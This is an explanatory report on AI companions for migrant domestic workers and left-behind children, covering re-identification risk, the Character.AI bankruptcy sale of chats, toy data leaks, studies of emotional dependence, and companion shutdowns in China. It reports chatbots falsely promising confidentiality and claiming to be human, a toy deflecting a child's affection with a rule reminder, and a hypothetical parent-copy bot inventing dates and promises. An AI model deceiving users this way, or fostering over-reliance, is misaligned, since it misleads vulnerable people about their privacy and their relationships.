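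A companion can give false reassurance even if its maker doesn't intend it to. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot that played a therapist on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. It told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The language model wrote a line that suited a therapist, but it had no control over what the company did with the conversation. Characters on the same site also claimed to be human when Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked them. A seven-year-old may be less likely than an adult to take that claim as part of the game.

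### What software can infer

Users also reveal facts they never state. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred people's location, income, age and sex from their writing, and warn that models may still be able to infer such details from incomplete or partly false answers. A false name therefore protects Wati less than she might expect.

When a migrant worker from Java writes to a companion in her own dialect, the dialect alone shows to within a few districts where she grew up. If she mentions breaking her fast, the software can guess her religion, and if she mentions the day she sends money home, it can guess when her employer pays her. She would reveal much less by writing to a generic assistant in standard Indonesian.

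A few personal details can be enough to identify someone. Imagine a domestic worker who uses a companion under a false name in a hypothetical place with 240,000 domestic workers. She has told it her home province, her district, the month she arrived and that her patient has dementia.

| Detail | Share of the remaining workers who fit | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 240,000 |
| Home province | 1 in 40 | 6,000 |
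| District | 1 in 50 | 120 |
| A patient with dementia | 1 in 10 | 12 |
| Month of arrival | 1 in 24 | 0.5 |

The expected number of workers who fit a description this specific is 240,000 × 1/40 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/24 = 0.5. Because the woman herself is known to fit, about 0.5 *other* workers would be expected to fit too. If such matches occur at random, the chance that nobody else fits is about 61 per cent (e^−0.5). Someone who found every match and picked one at random would choose the right woman about 79 per cent of the time.

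Multiplying the fractions assumes that the details are independent, so workers from her district must be as likely as anyone else to look after a patient with dementia or to have arrived in that month. In practice, arrivals are more clustered. If one recruiter had brought a third of the district's 120 workers over together, 40 of them would share her month of arrival and about four of those would have a patient with dementia, making her harder to pick out. If almost nobody else from her district came that month, she would be easier to find than the table suggests.

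The searcher also needs a list of workers to compare with the conversation. A stranger who comes across the conversation probably has no register of 240,000 workers, but a recruitment agency or an immigration office may have one that includes home addresses and arrival dates. The people with the most power over her may therefore be able to identify her from a record that is anonymous to most others.

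Removing names from conversations does little to hide who the users are. Zhan and colleagues planned to publish their participants' conversations and had consent to do so. They could easily replace an address with a placeholder, but a sequence of jobs and dates could still identify a participant, so they kept the conversations private. Months of conversation with a companion would contain far more such sequences than one short session.

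### What the company stores

A companion needs some stored data to remember details such as a user's exam on Friday, but the company chooses how much to keep. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

If an app offers a Banyumas sister, a Filipino aunt and a Sichuanese grandfather, the record of which one a user chose reveals where she comes from, even if she never mentions it. A list of everyone who talks to the Banyumas sister is close to a list of people from that part of Java who live abroad. Deleting a user's old messages would not remove the record of her choice unless the company deleted that too. For a persona built around a persecuted religion or a minority language, the list of users could endanger them more than anything they wrote.

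The database also contains information about people who never signed up. In her complaints, Wati describes her employer's father, his illness and his habits at night, and when she worries about home, she talks about her son and her mother. Participants in a trial by Zhan and colleagues also disclosed details about friends and relatives, who had no say in it.

Collecting and keeping such data can be unlawful even if none of it leaks. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing as of that order and had not told users clearly enough what it did with their data. Luka said that Replika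 was closed to minors but had no system for checking users' ages, so children could confide in the app and be treated as adults. The Garante considered the age checks Luka added later inadequate.

### Who else receives it

Companion apps share much private information in ordinary use. Many companion makers rent a language model from another company, and for each reply they send that company the user's message and whatever the app has retrieved from memory. Some platforms also let outsiders publish their own chatbots. Zhan and colleagues cite research showing that third parties could collect users' conversations through custom chatbots in OpenAI's store, which held more than three million such chatbots. A user who chooses a persona from her own province may not know who wrote it or where her messages go.

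The sale of a companion platform can transfer its entire archive of users' chats at once. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and set about selling its platform. Twelve million people were using the platform each month, typically for two hours a day, according to a US Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

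Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information for money. The policy also allowed the company to transfer their data if someone bought it. Character.AI had revised the policy in July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The Justice Department called the policy ambiguous and asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that the court would appoint an independent monitor to review the sale, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

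Forty-two attorneys general objected to the proposed terms for auctioning Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The data linked each chat to a profile and an internet address, which can indicate location, and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. In some chats, users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and physicians. The draft terms would have let the buyer disregard the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the data.

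The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was a one-day-old company when Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI had asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Character.AI later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

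Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, up from $10 million in the draft deal. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, but that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

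Leaving out the children's accounts is a large improvement on the draft, but it protects only children whom the company recognises as children. A 12-year-old who entered a false birth year may still be classed as an adult. The sale also includes the company's AI models. Jones argues that the court should first establish how Character.AI built them, since they may derive from data the company had no right to use.

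Adults have less protection. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst, told Smalley that a buyer should at least have to get customers to opt in before receiving their data. The announcement offers customers continued access to their chats and a general commitment to high privacy standards, but doesn't mention an opt-in. A user who reads only Indonesian would also have had trouble following a dispute held in English in a Delaware court over a few weeks.

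None of the Character.AI coverage concerns cultural tailoring, but if Mbak Rini's maker were sold in a similar way, the buyer would receive customers whom the app had already sorted by origin, language and perhaps religion. The Consumer Federation of America has warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit Character.AI's chats, as Rijo (2026) reported in *What the therapist bot heard*. Lenders, recruiters and fraudsters would all find a list of homesick workers with debts useful.

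### Leaks and seizures

In January 2026 a neighbour asked the security researcher Joseph Thacker whether two AI plush toys she had ordered for her children from a company called Bondu were safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes how he and a friend came across a web page with a Google login button. The page, which they expected to be a portal for parents, was the company's own control panel, and it accepted any Google account.

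HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, reports that a panel for AI toys exposed more than 50,000 chat logs. The panel showed transcripts of the children's conversations, along with their names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, relatives' names, and goals their parents had set for them. It also gave locations based on internet addresses. The researchers could have restarted the toys or changed their internal software.

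Bondu took the panel offline within ten minutes of receiving the full report and fixed the other faults by the next day. Its access logs showed no intruders besides the two researchers, so the case is evidence of exposure, with no sign that it led to harm. Bondu had also taken some precautions, such as automatically deleting audio recordings after a set period. But the sensitive data was there because the software supplied the model with the child's profile and earlier conversations, which let the toy reply like a friend who knew the child. Thacker also points out that Bondu's whole team shared customer support work, so every employee had access to the data even when the panel worked as intended.

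CloudPets, an older product, came closer to the situation of left-behind children. These stuffed animals contained no AI, but they carried voice messages between children and absent parents, and the company's advertisement showed a father on a business trip. Fortune (2017) reported that poor security made the customer records easy to steal. A toy that also talked back in the dialect of the child's village would produce a much fuller record than a few greetings.

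Adult companion apps have leaked private data too. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that two of them, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left about 43 million messages from more than 400,000 users open to anyone who found the server. The exposed data included IP addresses and device identifiers but no names. Omitting names gives limited protection when people have spent months describing their lives, as the example of the domestic worker shows.

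Private conversations can be exposed without a security flaw. A court or police force can order a company to hand over records, and a border officer or an employer can demand an unlocked phone. Even good encryption between the phone and the server does not help in either case, because the messages can be read at both ends. A promise of confidentiality from the persona would not bind the company or anyone demanding access.

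Wati's employer may be unable to read the Banyumas dialect she uses with Mbak Rini, and translation software may handle it badly. But anyone who can read it is more likely to come from her home area, and so more likely to recognise her or her family.

### Who threatens a worker

The person who could do the most harm with Wati's messages is probably her employer, who lives in the same flat and may pay for her phone or know its passcode. If he sees a notification asking whether she has called the agency about changing jobs, she could lose her current job and her housing. If she has told her companion, Mbak Rini, about a pregnancy, an illness or a plan to contact a union, he could read the messages and act on them without telling her how he knew.

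A recruiter knows less about a migrant worker's daily life than her employer does, but may be able to reach her family. The agency that arranged her job may hold her debt contract and her parents' address. If it learned that a worker in Taipei planned to leave before repaying her debt, it could put pressure on her family in Java. Its files could also help it identify her from an anonymous conversation.

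Immigration authorities matter most to workers who have broken a rule or fear that they have. Wati can mention her weekend job to a companion as she would to an older sister, but the chat leaves a dated, written record that officials could use as evidence. How easily they could obtain it depends on where the company keeps its data and which courts have jurisdiction over it, and she is unlikely to know either. The same transcript would pose a much smaller risk to a worker whose papers are in order and who does nothing her employer would mind.

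The evidence for these threats is indirect. The cases above show that companies hold intimate records and sometimes lose control of them, but none involves an employer, recruiter or immigration office using a companion's records against a worker. Such cases would be hard to detect, because a worker who loses her job may never find out what her employer had read.

### Who threatens a child

The company that runs a companion always has the user's data. It can study what keeps a lonely child talking and use that to sell a subscription, and the child is too young to judge whether the deal is fair. Even if the company never misuses the data, it may lose control of it through a breach or bankruptcy.

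The main danger from strangers is that they could use the details to win a child's trust. Someone who had read the Bondu records could have greeted a child by name, mentioned her grandmother and favourite game, and claimed to be a friend of her mother's. Most children who live with their parents could easily check such a story with them, but a left-behind child may be used to hearing from her mother through other people and might believe it.

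The third possible threat is someone in the user's own family. A child may tell a toy that her uncle hits her, and the uncle may be the adult who manages the toy's app. He could find out what she said through the ordinary parental login, which would put her at greater risk than a breach of the company's servers.

### How much a parent should see

Suppose that Wati, who lives abroad, sends her seven-year-old son a plush toy that talks like a big brother. He lives with his grandmother, but an app on Wati's phone could show her everything he says to the toy. There are good reasons to let her look. She is responsible for him, he cannot judge what is safe to tell a company, and no one else is likely to notice if the toy gives him bad advice or a stranger gets into the account. The app may also be one of the few ways she can learn how he is.

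Giving a parent access to full transcripts also has drawbacks. The children in Firmino's example who confided more in a robot than in an adult might have held back if they had expected the adult to read what they said. If a son knows that his mother sees everything, he may stop telling the companion that he misses her, to spare her feelings. If he does not know and later finds out, he loses both his mother and the companion as confidants. The company must also store full transcripts to provide them, so a leak can expose more.

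In a separated family, it can be unclear who counts as the parent. Wati is the boy's mother, but his grandmother has the toy, the home internet connection and possibly the login. A system that shares everything a child says with "the parent" may in practice share it with whichever adult set up the account. US law also requires a parent's approval before data about a child under 13 is shared, which assumes that the parent is available and acting in the child's interest.

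How much parents can read should depend largely on the child's age. Access to a seven-year-old's conversations is easier to defend than access to a 15-year-old's, since older children have more to keep private and are better able to look after themselves. For teenagers, it would be better to send an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger and leave the rest unread. The child should know in advance what triggers an alert and who receives it. There should also be a second recipient outside the household, such as a school counsellor or a child helpline, because a warning about an uncle does more harm than good if it goes to the uncle's phone.

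## Emotional dependence in isolated children and adults

Emotional dependence builds up over hundreds of ordinary conversations, so an alert triggered by a dangerous message would rarely catch it. Its harmful form is emotional over-reliance, in which turning to an AI for comfort becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. A person can be fond of a companion for years without becoming over-reliant on it.

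### How dependence can feed itself

Suppose Wati feels lonely one night and opens the app. Mbak Rini agrees that the old man was unfair, and Wati feels better. On the next bad night she opens the app sooner, because it helped last time. On her Sunday off she could sit with other Indonesian workers at Taipei's main railway station, but she is tired, and Mbak Rini never gossips or asks for a loan. After a few months the other women stop inviting her. Her evenings are now emptier, which gives her more reason to open the app.

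In this loop, loneliness leads people to use a companion, its validation brings relief, relief leads to more use, and the extra use crowds out other people. Experiments give some support to the two middle steps, although the relief may not last. The evidence for the first and last steps is mostly correlational or self-reported.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports that people who seek out companion chatbots often say they wanted more connection. It also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, and those participants then attributed more of a mind to AI agents. Expecting to be lonely can therefore make a machine seem more like a person, but this result does not show that lonely people go on to use AI companions more. Researchers cannot make people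 lonely for months to see whether they take up a companion.

### What trials of companion use have found

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 adults who matched the make-up of the British population. Each participant talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal numbers of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. The warm versions joked, described having feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. For comparison, another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

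In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended. This sadness increased in every group, but faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

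Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but they can separate, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this separation in people who used warm chatbots, who enjoyed them less over time yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas that feeling normally deepens in a healthy friendship. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their mental and social well-being. Wati might therefore keep opening the app long after it has stopped making her feel better.

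Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put some people off. A developer could reach that level without building anything extreme. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer ones tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model already behaved as if it had received about a quarter of the full dose of warmth.

People who discussed personal matters also relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by about 9 points. They were more comfortable sharing personal information, and that difference more than doubled between the first week and the fourth. This suggests that people open up over time when they talk about their own lives, which the privacy trial by Zhan and colleagues did not settle.

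These effects are modest, and they come from a cross-section of British adults who spent a few minutes a day on an assigned task. Kirk and colleagues did not recruit isolated people specifically, and a lonely carer who talks to a companion for two hours a night could react more strongly or in a different way.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study that measured loneliness directly in 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student felt less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Unlike Wati, students have plenty of potential friends within reach. But the study paired strangers by text, and a charity could do the same for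 two carers who speak the same dialect at very little cost.

Guingrich and Graziano ran the trial that bears most directly on the fourth link. They assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. This is evidence against the idea that a companion quickly crowds out friends, but participants in the chatbot group had to chat for only three and a half hours in total, less than some heavy users spend in a day.

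Within the chatbot group, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report a greater effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as more humanlike, which in turn increases its effect. Their main measure ignored the direction of the effect, so a person who thought Replika had helped her friendships counted the same as one who thought it had harmed them. The study randomly assigned who used the chatbot, but not who wanted company or who found it humanlike, so these findings are correlational.

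By contrast, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely Chinese college students who used Replika became less lonely than the comparison group after one, three and five months. The students were much lonelier than the average participant in the British trial, and the study lasted longer than any of the trials above. Companions may well help the most isolated people even when the population average doesn't show it. These people could still become dependent, because someone who gets real relief from only one source has good reason to keep relying on it.

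### What dependence looks like in real conversations

Real users decide how much to talk to a chatbot, unlike trial participants, who are all assigned the same small amount of use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated for research. Removing histories that consisted only of role-played stories left 114 conversations from 110 English-speaking adults. Three to five people read each conversation and labelled every user message that showed any of 14 behaviours linked to emotional over-reliance. The study kept only the labels that most readers agreed on.

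At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 conversations, or 63.2 per cent. Only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages contained one.

| What the user did | Conversations (of 72) | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
| Shared details of their private life | 35 | 608 |
| Trusted its personal advice or judgement | 22 | 201 |
| Depended on it for comfort or closeness | 16 | 178 |
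| Let it judge their feelings or make weighty personal decisions | 13 | 87 |
| Took on a mood from its words | 9 | 32 |
| Became upset when it stepped out of its role | 8 | 42 |
| Felt hurt or rejected by it | 6 | 24 |
| Called it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 16 |
| Said it reduced their need for other people | 5 | 5 |
| Said it filled a gap in human company | 4 | 7 |
| Made it part of their identity | 3 | 26 |
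| Feared losing it, or feared that it would change | 2 | 27 |
| Kept returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

The 63.2 per cent does not mean that nearly two-thirds of users were over-reliant. The two most common behaviours were treating the AI as a companion and telling it about one's life, and people download these apps to do both. The behaviours that best fit compulsive or exclusive use are near the bottom of the table. A few people also account for most of the total, since five conversations contained 61 per cent of the marked messages.

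Nguyen and colleagues use a separate list of 35 relational harms, meaning bad outcomes that arise within or through the relationship with the AI. Together the two lists make up their Taxonomy of Relational Risks. Over-reliance is defined by how a person uses a companion, not by whether it harms her, so researchers can investigate whether one leads to the other. The distinction also avoids treating every close attachment as a disorder, and it allows for harm without dependence, as in one brief chat with a new character that went badly over mismatched humour.

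The readers found harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5 per cent. They counted a bad outcome only if the text tied it to the AI, so a user merely mentioning her grief about a job loss did not count. Most of the 117 instances of harm were bad feelings such as anger, distress or sadness. The lists of over-reliance and harm are not fully separate, though, because the harms include "dependency" and "attachment", which make up 24 of the instances. Some of the overlap that Nguyen and colleagues report between the two therefore follows from their definitions.

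An AI companion can both help and harm the same person. One woman credited her AI partner with helping to keep her alive, and later felt guilty for not making enough time for it. Another confided in a chatbot about her family, and it sensibly encouraged her to see a therapist. She could not afford one, and the suggestion left her more distressed. Wati would be in a similar position if Mbak Rini told her to find a counsellor in Taipei who spoke her dialect.

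The conversations are weak evidence about how dependence develops. Among users whose histories had usable dates, the median history covered only about two and a half hours. Transcripts also contain little about users' lives offline, so they could easily omit a friendship that faded. Nguyen and colleagues used language models to detect the 14 behaviours automatically, and the models detected 12 of them reasonably well. They missed every instance of the other two, which were saying that the AI reduced the need for other people and returning despite trying to stop. Those two are the clearest signs that dependence has become self-reinforcing, but the test included only six examples of them, so it provides little evidence about how well software might detect them.

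### How children understand a companion

Children differ from these adults in what they think they are talking to. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots built on language models. It identifies four features that lead children to treat a chatbot as human: a humanlike persona, supportive company, help that adapts to the child, and a non-human body such as a fantasy creature. Coherent conversation is enough for a child to treat a plush animal as human, even if it doesn't look like a person.

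The review describes children who form social ties with chatbots, test social boundaries on them and explain the chatbots' breakdowns with human stories. It also reports "dual consciousness", in which a child holds two views of the chatbot at once. A girl might say that her toy is a computer and still worry that it will be lonely in the cupboard.

Age changes the balance between those views. In their review, Jayathilake and Ma draw on a theory that people's understanding of AI develops in stages similar to those of childhood. At the stage that corresponds to ages two to six, a child treats the AI as a social partner. From about six to twelve, the child understands what AI is useful for but not how it works, and only later can the child reason about the system behind it. A reminder that "I am an AI" may therefore mean very little to a five-year-old. The review also uses a theory of anthropomorphism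 in which people without human company more readily see human qualities in things. This would apply to a left-behind child, but the review does not test such children separately.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a project on children up to the age of five that focused on disadvantaged areas. Researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent. Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might simply be vivid imagination.

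*Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes an AI toy that often responded poorly to children. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested changing the subject. When another child said it was time to sleep, the toy explained that it did not sleep. Better models will probably fix most of these failures, but a toy that always responded well would give a child more reason to become attached to it.

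The Cambridge sessions were short and had adults close by, so they are evidence of affection and frustration but cannot be evidence of dependence. A child in London who got an odd answer could turn to a parent, whereas a left-behind child might have only a grandmother in the next room who did not know what the toy had said.

Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, argue that children learn from the friction in human relationships, such as coping with another person's needs, or hurting someone's feelings and making up afterwards. Even a toy that works well may not provide this friction, because it has no needs of its own. One of the two writers watched a toy with a low battery tell a five-year-old to find a charger. The boy searched the house, and the toy never suggested asking an adult.

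Very little research exists to settle such arguments. Spichak reports that companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025, while the Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all published before toys with modern language models became common. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a review of more than 30 policy papers and reports on children and AI, which found that only about 5 per cent of the research dealt with relationships and attachment.

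### What parents and teenagers notice

Teenagers and parents give different accounts of young people's use of AI companions. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts on the subject from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums. They used a language model to sort the posts by theme and checked the results against human readers' judgments.

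| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI taking the place of human contact | 9% | 9% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Teenagers raised dependence more often than any other risk. One described spending about forty hours with a companion over two days without sleep or food. Others said that talking to a chatbot had eased their depression, or that they had nobody else to confide in.

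Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what a parent can see from outside the conversation. Late-night use leaves a child tired, and a sexual message stands out when a parent reads the log. A teenager venting about a quarrel with a friend leaves no such sign, so emotional support is the use parents most often miss. The parents in these posts mainly restricted or monitored their children's use. Only 3 per cent of the posts described a parent and child using a companion together.

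A mother who works in another province cannot even see that her son looks tired at breakfast. If she hears from him less often, she may put it down to his age, when he has started telling an AI companion what he used to tell her. Parents on Reddit also described their children confiding in them less, and teenagers wrote about losing contact with friends and partners.

These are counts of posts by people who chose to write in English on a public website, so they cannot show how common dependence is. They also rely on people's own explanations, which can reverse cause and effect. A teenager who says she stopped seeing friends because of an app may have turned to the app after the friendships failed. The fourth link in the loop is therefore supported by plausible first-hand accounts, but no experiment has confirmed it.

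Studies of left-behind children are scarcer still, even where researchers are working in their schools. The pre-analysis plan for *AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in ten primary schools in rural Hunan. The researchers surveyed 3,552 pupils and offered parenting guidance, including an AI chatbot, to some families of the 2,505 who had a parent at home. They study the other 1,047, who had no parent at home, only for possible spillover effects from classmates. The chatbot is also an adviser for parents, not a companion for children.

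The grandparents who bring up many of these children may be lonely too. The registry entry for *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* describes a trial, led from Peking University and due to end in June 2026, that would randomly assign whole villages to receive an AI companion or continue as usual. Its results could show whether the companion helps older rural people, but would reveal little about the children they live with.

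### Copies of an absent parent

A companion for a left-behind child could imitate the child's own mother. Simpler versions are already on sale. Hush Hollow's *How can you read your kids a bedtime story when you're away?* promotes voice cloning, in which a parent makes one recording and software narrates a new story in that voice every night, with no live call. A similar service, StoryBee, promises travelling parents that it will "extend" rather than replace them. Neither sales pitch is evidence of how the stories affect a child.

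There is a reasonable case for such a product. Wati is often putting the old man to bed when her son is going to sleep in Banyumas. Small children find phone calls hard, and they soon tire of a recording of one favourite book. A new story in his mother's voice and dialect could keep both familiar to him during a two-year contract. It would also end after ten minutes, unlike an open-ended conversation. Xu and colleagues' *Accompany Sleep* (2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, applied AI bedtime stories to left-behind children. It would take a long trial to find out whether such stories make a child less lonely over a year.

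Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?* urges caution because a bedtime story gives parent and child a moment of closeness and a shared memory. When a cloned voice tells the story, only the child remembers it. If Wati's son asks her the next day what happened to the dragon, she won't know which dragon he means unless the service sent her the story too. The nightly recording may also make a tired mother feel that she doesn't need to call.

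A chatbot that answers as the mother is a much more serious step than a voice that reads a story. The boy will ask it when she is coming home. The chatbot does not have this information and may make up a date, which he then counts down to. It can also make promises in her name, say she forgives him for something she would not have forgiven, or tell him she is not angry when she is. A child under six may not be able to tell the chatbot from his real mother.

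The nearest documented case involves an adult. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a woman named Chen who built a companion modelled on her former boyfriend. She gave it details of his background and speech habits, uploaded recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She had wanted to say what she had held back, but the companion made her cling harder to the past. It was always available and more attentive than he had been, and she came to value it above her real memories of him.

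Chen had lost her boyfriend for good, whereas Wati intends to go home, and the danger is that her son will compare her with the copy. On the phone she may be exhausted, short of time and cross about his marks, while the copy has unlimited patience. When she returns, he may find her disappointing, which would harm the relationship that the product is supposed to protect. We cannot tell from one case how often this would happen, and some children might treat the copy as a game. On present evidence, it is defensible to offer a story that his mother has chosen and can read herself, but not to give a young child a conversational copy of her.

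### What happens when a companion disappears

In July 2026, several large Chinese services removed their custom personas to comply with a new rule against encouraging emotional dependence. According to Sixth Tone, Alibaba's Qwen shut down the feature on 15 July, the day the rule took effect. ByteDance's Doubao did the same that day and gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted the characters. Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’* that Tencent also closed its companion service.

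Some users reacted to the shutdown as they might have to a death or a breakup. Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, told Fu she cried for days. A postgraduate in Kunming had talked to a companion based on a video-game character, at one point for more than five hours a day, and credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. After the shutdown she built similar characters on other platforms and looked for traces of the old one in each, but they always disappointed her. A user in Hebei who had few friends at school said her life gradually became boring.

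Moving a companion to another app is difficult because copying its instructions does not transfer its language model or stored memories. Doubao and Maoxiang did not share servers, and users suspected that transferred characters would not be the ones they knew. One woman who used her companion to write stories gave up on Maoxiang because of the advertisements and because the AI broke character so easily.

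Other evidence also links distress to losing access to a chatbot. In the British trial, sadness about the end of conversations rose most when access was about to stop. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after Soulmate, another companion app, closed. Even a short interruption can be distressing. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, one teenager who relied on a chatbot to hold back suicidal thoughts asked during an outage how to manage without it.

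News reports cannot show how common such reactions were. Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024, but nobody has counted how many of their users grieved, and reporters look for people who did. Grief also does not prove over-reliance, since people mourn friends who were good for them. Song Wenxin, a designer who spoke to Fu, had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Her situation was the closest in these reports to a migrant worker's, and she said she had never become very attached.

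Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. These measures would help Wati less than most users. A persona that speaks Banyumas dialect has a small market, so its maker has less financial reason to keep it running. If it shuts down, Wati may find no other app that can replace Mbak Rini, and by then she might also have lost touch with the women at the station.

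## Relying on a companion for safety decisions: migrant and remote workers

The women at Taipei's main station gave Wati practical knowledge as well as company. They could tell her which clinic had a nurse who spoke Indonesian, how much an agency could deduct from her pay, and what had happened to a friend who left her employer. After losing touch with them, she takes those questions to Mbak Rini. Many involve safety decisions, meaning choices on which someone's health, physical safety, freedom or livelihood depends. Emotional over-reliance may make her ask more often, but a user can follow a companion's advice about a medicine without being attached to the companion.

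### From comfort to advice

The change can happen within one ongoing conversation. Wati complains that her back hurts and, after the companion sympathises, asks whether she can take two of the old man's painkillers. The next week he nearly falls in the bath, and she asks how to lift him alone. When her pay arrives short, she asks whether to complain. Later she mentions that a relative of her employer has started coming into her room at night, and asks whether she should leave the flat and where she could go. The companion answers all of these questions in the same older-sister persona, whereas offline she might have taken them to a pharmacist, a nurse, a labour office and the police, each responsible for getting one kind of answer right.

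Some users may prefer to get safety help from an AI that also fills another role. Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, asked 13 American parents and their teenage children to imagine AI agents that would help keep a household safe. The families wanted a household manager that would also spot scams, a tutor that would also teach safe driving, and a therapist that would also deal with cyberbullying, rather than a separate safety agent. These agents were imaginary and the families were not isolated, but their preference suggests why a person might ask a familiar persona about a danger before looking for a specialist.

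Migrant workers have already used AI to get past language and cultural barriers in their host countries' healthcare systems, according to research cited in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026).

### Seven domestic workers in Singapore

Teng (2026), in *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, describes people in almost the same position as Wati. The seven participants were women aged 23 to 50 who worked in Singapore, had cared for older people and spoke at least basic English. The researchers recruited them in public places where domestic workers spend time, or through other participants. Their median score on a standard questionnaire indicated mild strain from caregiving.

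Each woman attended one session of 60 to 90 minutes. She recalled a difficult incident at work, then discussed it with a chatbot called Sophia while telling the researchers what she was thinking. Sophia's standing instructions were to listen without judgment, ask open questions, and give no medical, legal or financial advice.

Five of the women found the replies reassuring. Two told Sophia things they would not have told other people. Four managed well despite limited English, often typing short or broken sentences. Three struggled at first to write detailed messages in English and felt more at ease in their own languages. One had trouble with some English words in Sophia's replies.

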